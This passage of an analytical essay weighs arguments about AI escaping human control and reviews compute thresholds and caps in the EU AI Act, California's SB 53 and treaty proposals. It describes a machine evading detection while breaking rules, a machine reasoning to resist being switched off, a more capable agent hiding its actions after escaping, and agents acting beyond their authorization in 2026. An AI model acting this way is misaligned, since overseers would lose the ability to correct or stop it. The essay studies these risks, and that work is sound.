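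Branwen replies that the argument concerns the work needed to find perfect answers in the worst cases. In practice, programs that don't compare every route have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change a problem to make it easier, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise where they are.

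Branwen's other reply is that a small advantage can be decisive. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and small advantages add up over repeated contests. If Komodo had a 94% chance of winning each game against Carlsen, it would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. This calculation ignores draws, but a longer match does favor the stronger player.

However, repetition doesn't always favour the stronger side, because a small advantage is most valuable to a side that can fail and try again. Suppose people permanently shut down a machine the first time they catch it breaking a rule. Even if it has a 99% chance of avoiding detection each time, it has only a 37% chance of breaking rules 100 times without being caught. Repetition favours the machine if it can try again after each failure and needs to succeed only once to escape.

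### Whether a machine would resist control

Whether a machine could escape human control matters little unless it would act against us. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun similarly argues that AI systems won't have a self-preservation instinct unless people build one in.

Russell replies that a machine doesn't need such an instinct. A machine will usually fail to achieve its objective, whatever that is, if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. He therefore thinks people couldn't rely on the off switch, because a superintelligent machine would already have thought of it and taken precautions. This answers the claim that only a machine with human emotions would resist. But Russell overstates this when he says any objective will have this effect. A machine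 whose objective is to finish one calculation and then switch itself off has no reason to stay on afterwards.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell accepts that it might understand them, but says it would not treat them as problems if its objective did not take them into account.

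Pinker also expects the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to eliminate serious risks from AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so it is no reason to stop pointing them out. He agrees that the risks can be overcome and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

A simplified example shows why uncertainty could help. Suppose a machine aims only to benefit its owner, and it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine lets her decide, and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave her in control of the switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell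 and colleagues, including Russell, analysed this kind of case in 2017.

The machine's reason to let its owner decide can disappear as it learns more. If it is now 99% sure that the action is good, and she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, acting immediately has an expected value of 9.8, while letting her decide has about 9.4. She may not lose much when the machine ignores her if its confidence is justified, but if it is mistaken about what she wants, she can no longer correct it. Intelligence can therefore affect a machine's willingness to accept control, even when the machine is designed to help.

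### What the proof about containment rules out

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee control of a superintelligence. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever finish, and the same limit makes it impossible to calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

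No program can always determine correctly whether running another program would harm people, so no containment method that relies on such a checker is possible. A program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and do something harmful if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, but a perfect checker would have to settle this question, because the program is harmful only if its search ends. The same harmful step could follow any other harmless program, so the checker could determine whether every such program finishes, which is impossible.

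The proof doesn't settle whether people can control a particular system. A checker that can't classify every program may still classify many correctly, and an operator could refuse to run the rest. She would lose some harmless programs, but she wouldn't have to solve the halting problem. She could also stop any program still running after an hour, although this wouldn't prevent harm within that hour.

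The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence, since it applies to any computer that can run any program. An ordinary laptop is close enough to such a computer for practical purposes, but the halting problem doesn't imply that laptops will escape human control. The same theorem would limit a superintelligence, which couldn't write a perfect checker for its successors or for the systems people use against it.

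Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes part of the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. Fox finds that the theorem doesn't in general apply to traits of machines, such as being contained or moral. It may therefore be logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, though he doesn't claim that anyone knows how. He thinks proofs may be possible for certain kinds of system and requirements, such as that people can switch the system off, but he calls mathematical certainty a tremendously high bar. People accept bridges and aircraft on weaker evidence than a proof, but someone who believes that a single failure with a superintelligence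 would be permanent may reasonably want stronger evidence.

### Agency without superintelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the more immediate danger is agency, which he defines as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He says intelligence alone doesn't motivate any behaviour. Evolution produced agency long before intelligence. Bacteria have agency because they capture energy, maintain themselves and reproduce. A simple robot that could build its own replacements might spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does a lot of damage without planning anything.

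Hossaini recommends restricting machines that draw energy directly from their environment, and auditing energy use in computer networks for signs of emerging agents. He argues convincingly that harm doesn't require much intelligence, but his biological definition of agency seems too narrow to identify the danger. He cites smallpox as an example of widespread harm, yet he describes viruses as inert outside cells and doesn't count them as alive. An AI agent could do harm while running on servers whose owner pays the electricity bill, and an energy audit might find nothing unusual.

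In 2026, AI agents from leading developers acted outside their authorization on several occasions, although none of them was superintelligent. To escape human control for a while, an agent therefore needs a goal, access to tools and a gap in the safeguards, but it doesn't need to be more intelligent than people. Intelligence may matter more after the escape, because a more capable agent would probably be better at hiding what it had done and at preventing people from stopping it. If so, the risk of losing control increases with an agent's intelligence, but it exists even when people are more intelligent than the agent.

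### What the four views predict

If intelligence is the amount of computation, the danger of a machine escaping control should grow with its computation, and people could anticipate that danger by tracking hardware. A machine with less computation than its supervisors should be fairly easy to control, and limiting its computation would be a direct way to keep it controllable. This prediction fails if a better method lets a small system plan better than a large one, as Pocket Fritz 4 outperformed much faster chess machines. On Deutsch's version of the view, people could in principle understand a superintelligence's plans, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

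Legg and Hutter's definition connects intelligence with power most directly, since achieving goals in many environments is close to Russell's definition of power. An agent with a high score should do well in many situations where others oppose it. But the score is an average that gives more weight to simple environments, and our world counts for little in it because a detailed description of our world would be very long. An agent could therefore score higher than every person and still lose to people in our world. The definition also lets whoever sets the reward decide what counts as success. An agent that cares only about reward will cooperate while cooperation brings the most reward, but it has a reason to seize control of the reward if it can.

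On the efficiency view, the most intelligent machine is the one that needs the least experience to learn something new. Changing the safeguards often would give little protection against it, because it might find a way around a new one after seeing it once or twice. A less efficient system might be unable to do so until its developers retrained it. But low efficiency doesn't make a system safe. A program with extensive built-in hacking skill would score low on Chollet's measure and could still break into a power station's computers.

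Pluralists would expect control to depend on which abilities a machine has and where people use it. A system that excels at persuasion and hacking might escape supervision even if it fails at tasks a child can do, though those failures might later give people a way to stop it. Good results in mathematics would be weak evidence about whether it could deceive its operators, so pluralists would test each ability relevant to control separately.

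## Whether limits on computation would preserve human control

If the amount of computation determined how intelligent a machine is, governments could keep machines below a dangerous level by limiting their computation. Inspectors could enforce such a limit fairly easily, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A cap is therefore the practical test of the view that computation measures intelligence. The main laws that now mention computation use it to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't cap it.

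### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (*Article 51*, European Commission text of July 2026). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to the online guide *EU AI Act*. The developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this class, based on criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input the model handles (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

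California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The most demanding duties fall on developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million, the National Law Review explains. These developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those who don't comply. An earlier American threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

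### Computation as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends computation as an initial filter. Computation correlates with models' capabilities and risks, and it is easier to measure than the other inputs to a model. The filter identifies models for closer examination but doesn't by itself justify restricting them, so a false alarm does little harm. The EU takes much the same approach. A recital of its AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

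Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in the same year that the relationship between computation and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. A threshold based on computation will miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train.

In the data on 809 language models, training compute explained 32% of the variation in test scores. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it leaves far too much variation unexplained to show that every model below a compute threshold is safe.

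Defenders of compute thresholds have since focused on fixing them. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) accept that many of the criticisms are reasonable, but think lawmakers use thresholds because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. One loophole is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one and gains similar abilities with much less computation. Under the EU's guidelines, regulators partly close this loophole by including the computation used for the original model when they decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose.

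Newer proposals also use computation as a threshold. Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws that only require transparency are no longer enough. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that the company wants mandatory outside testing of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending would also face testing, however much computation their models used. The government could block a model that posed severe risks, based on the test results rather than the number of operations.

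### Proposals for a cap

Some people want to forbid large training runs altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that borrows principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

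Many existing models were trained with more computation than this cap allows. It would have permitted Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but not DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They also want it in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run that model, which would take much more invasive measures.

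To stop secret training, the coalition would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 16 of them running at full speed would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which runs need approval. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so someone with that much money could still secretly do a run that should have had approval.

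### How quickly a threshold erodes

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 / log *g* years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, using the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly improvement | Time until it needs 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until it needs 10²⁴ FLOP |
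|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | Under 7 months | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, an ability that now requires computation at California's threshold would be possible under MIRI's cap in a little over four years.

It isn't obvious which rate to use, but the lower ones are probably a better guide to abilities that no model has yet. The highest estimates are based on the least computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which is what matters for a cap, but they partly reflect small models that learned from larger ones. If a cap worked, nobody could train new larger models for the small ones to learn from.

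The rate of algorithmic progress may also rise. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Its estimate covers improvement from every cause, but if algorithmic progress alone doubled its pace, a threefold gain each year would become ninefold, and a tenfold reduction in the computation needed would take about one year.

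*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pointed out that cheaper hardware also makes a limit harder to enforce. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half.

Meanwhile, developers keep spending more, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so regulators have a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. But keeping a fixed dangerous ability out of reach requires lowering it.

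### From training to inference

A threshold for training compute also does not account for what a model can do when it runs with more computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it.

The extra computation a model uses to answer hard questions can be small compared with the computation used to train it. Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and normally uses 10¹⁵ FLOP to answer a question. Using a thousand times as much on each of a thousand hard problems would take 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the training compute. A company might find this too expensive to offer to millions of users, but someone planning a single cyberattack might be able to afford it.

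More inference compute helps only up to a point, though. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a model at GPT-4's level might benefit little from most of a 100,000-fold increase, because getting past that point takes a lot of research. Regulators could try to count inference compute too, but the total would then depend on how each person uses the model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another.

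### Lowering the limit and restricting research

When changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware erode a computation threshold, the usual response is to adjust it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to do so when necessary. California's system is weaker. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's technology department makes annual recommendations to the Legislature. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower a cap on computation to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove their systems were safe.

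A cap that keeps falling would eventually affect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the largest permitted group of chips would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two after two years and below one after three. They accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

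Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. They worry about sudden advances as much as gradual ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation than present methods do. Under their proposal, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

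Restricting research is much harder than counting chips, because ideas take up no space and use no electricity. Anyone who proposes restricting research also accepts that a hardware limit is not enough by itself. If computation were the same as intelligence, that limit would be enough, and nobody would need to restrict the study of algorithms.

### What the 2026 calls to slow down ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers create AIs above a specified level of capability.

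The heads of the leading companies have made similar proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would slow development and prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, though he rejects a complete pause. He wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, based mainly on perplexity, which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation of "model IQ".

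Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the prediction error that scaling laws relate to training compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability the models gave to the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to at least 45%.

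A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation because it accounts for better algorithms, which lower a model's perplexity by making training more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

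But perplexity shares some of computation's weaknesses. Pachocki acknowledges, in the list that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that it doesn't reflect the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers also use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, perplexity would be at best an ordinal scale of intelligence in Stevens's terms, because equal reductions would not mean equal gains. A limit on perplexity would also be harder to enforce than a limit on computation. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips before it starts, but they can measure perplexity only once a model exists and they have access to it.

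Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computation that AI companies use to make models more capable. Companies would first report how they use their computation, and independent auditors would check the reports. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed computation to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover.

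Larsen and Dean treat computation as a resource that researchers use up, so their proposal doesn't depend on computation being a measure of a model's intelligence. This may make their limit more robust than a cap on single training runs. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so limiting their experiments should also slow the algorithmic progress that makes other limits less effective, though someone could still find a better algorithm with pencil and paper.

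### What a cap can limit

The weakest version of the throughput view holds that a mind needs some minimum amount of computation, which implies that a low enough cap would prevent superintelligence. But that minimum is hard to find. A brain performs an estimated 8 × 10²³ FLOP over 25 years, slightly less than MIRI's cap, so a method that learned as efficiently as a person could produce an adult's abilities in a permitted training run. The estimate is very uncertain and leaves out what people inherit from evolution, but the comparison suggests that the cap would work mainly because today's methods are inefficient.

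A limit on the computation used to run models would more reliably restrict how fast they run and how many run at once. If Deutsch is right that minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge, this would remove much of a machine's advantage and give people more time to understand its plans. It would do little to reduce an advantage in knowledge.

On Legg and Hutter's definition, computation is only one cause of success, so no amount of it corresponds to a fixed level of intelligence. A cap on computation would rule out agents that succeed by checking enormous numbers of possibilities, but an agent with a better method could still score highly. To keep machines below a given level of intelligence on this definition, regulators would have to test how well the machines achieve goals, including when people try to stop them.

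The efficiency view suggests that a cap on computation could inadvertently encourage more intelligent systems. Companies that can't use more computation would compete by finding methods that learn more from the same amount. Chollet's measure counts experience and prior knowledge, not operations, but processing experience takes computation, so a developer under a cap would also want methods that need less experience. Someone who equates intelligence with this kind of efficiency should consider restrictions on research more important than restrictions on chips.

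Pluralists would object that a general cap treats all abilities alike. It would restrict a large model for translating medical records as much as one for planning cyberattacks, while a small program built only for hacking could stay far below the cap. Scher and colleagues make exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but someone has to decide which uses are safe, and they can't do that by counting operations. A cap could still reduce the chance that one system becomes better than people at everything, if the only known way to build such a system is to train a very large model.
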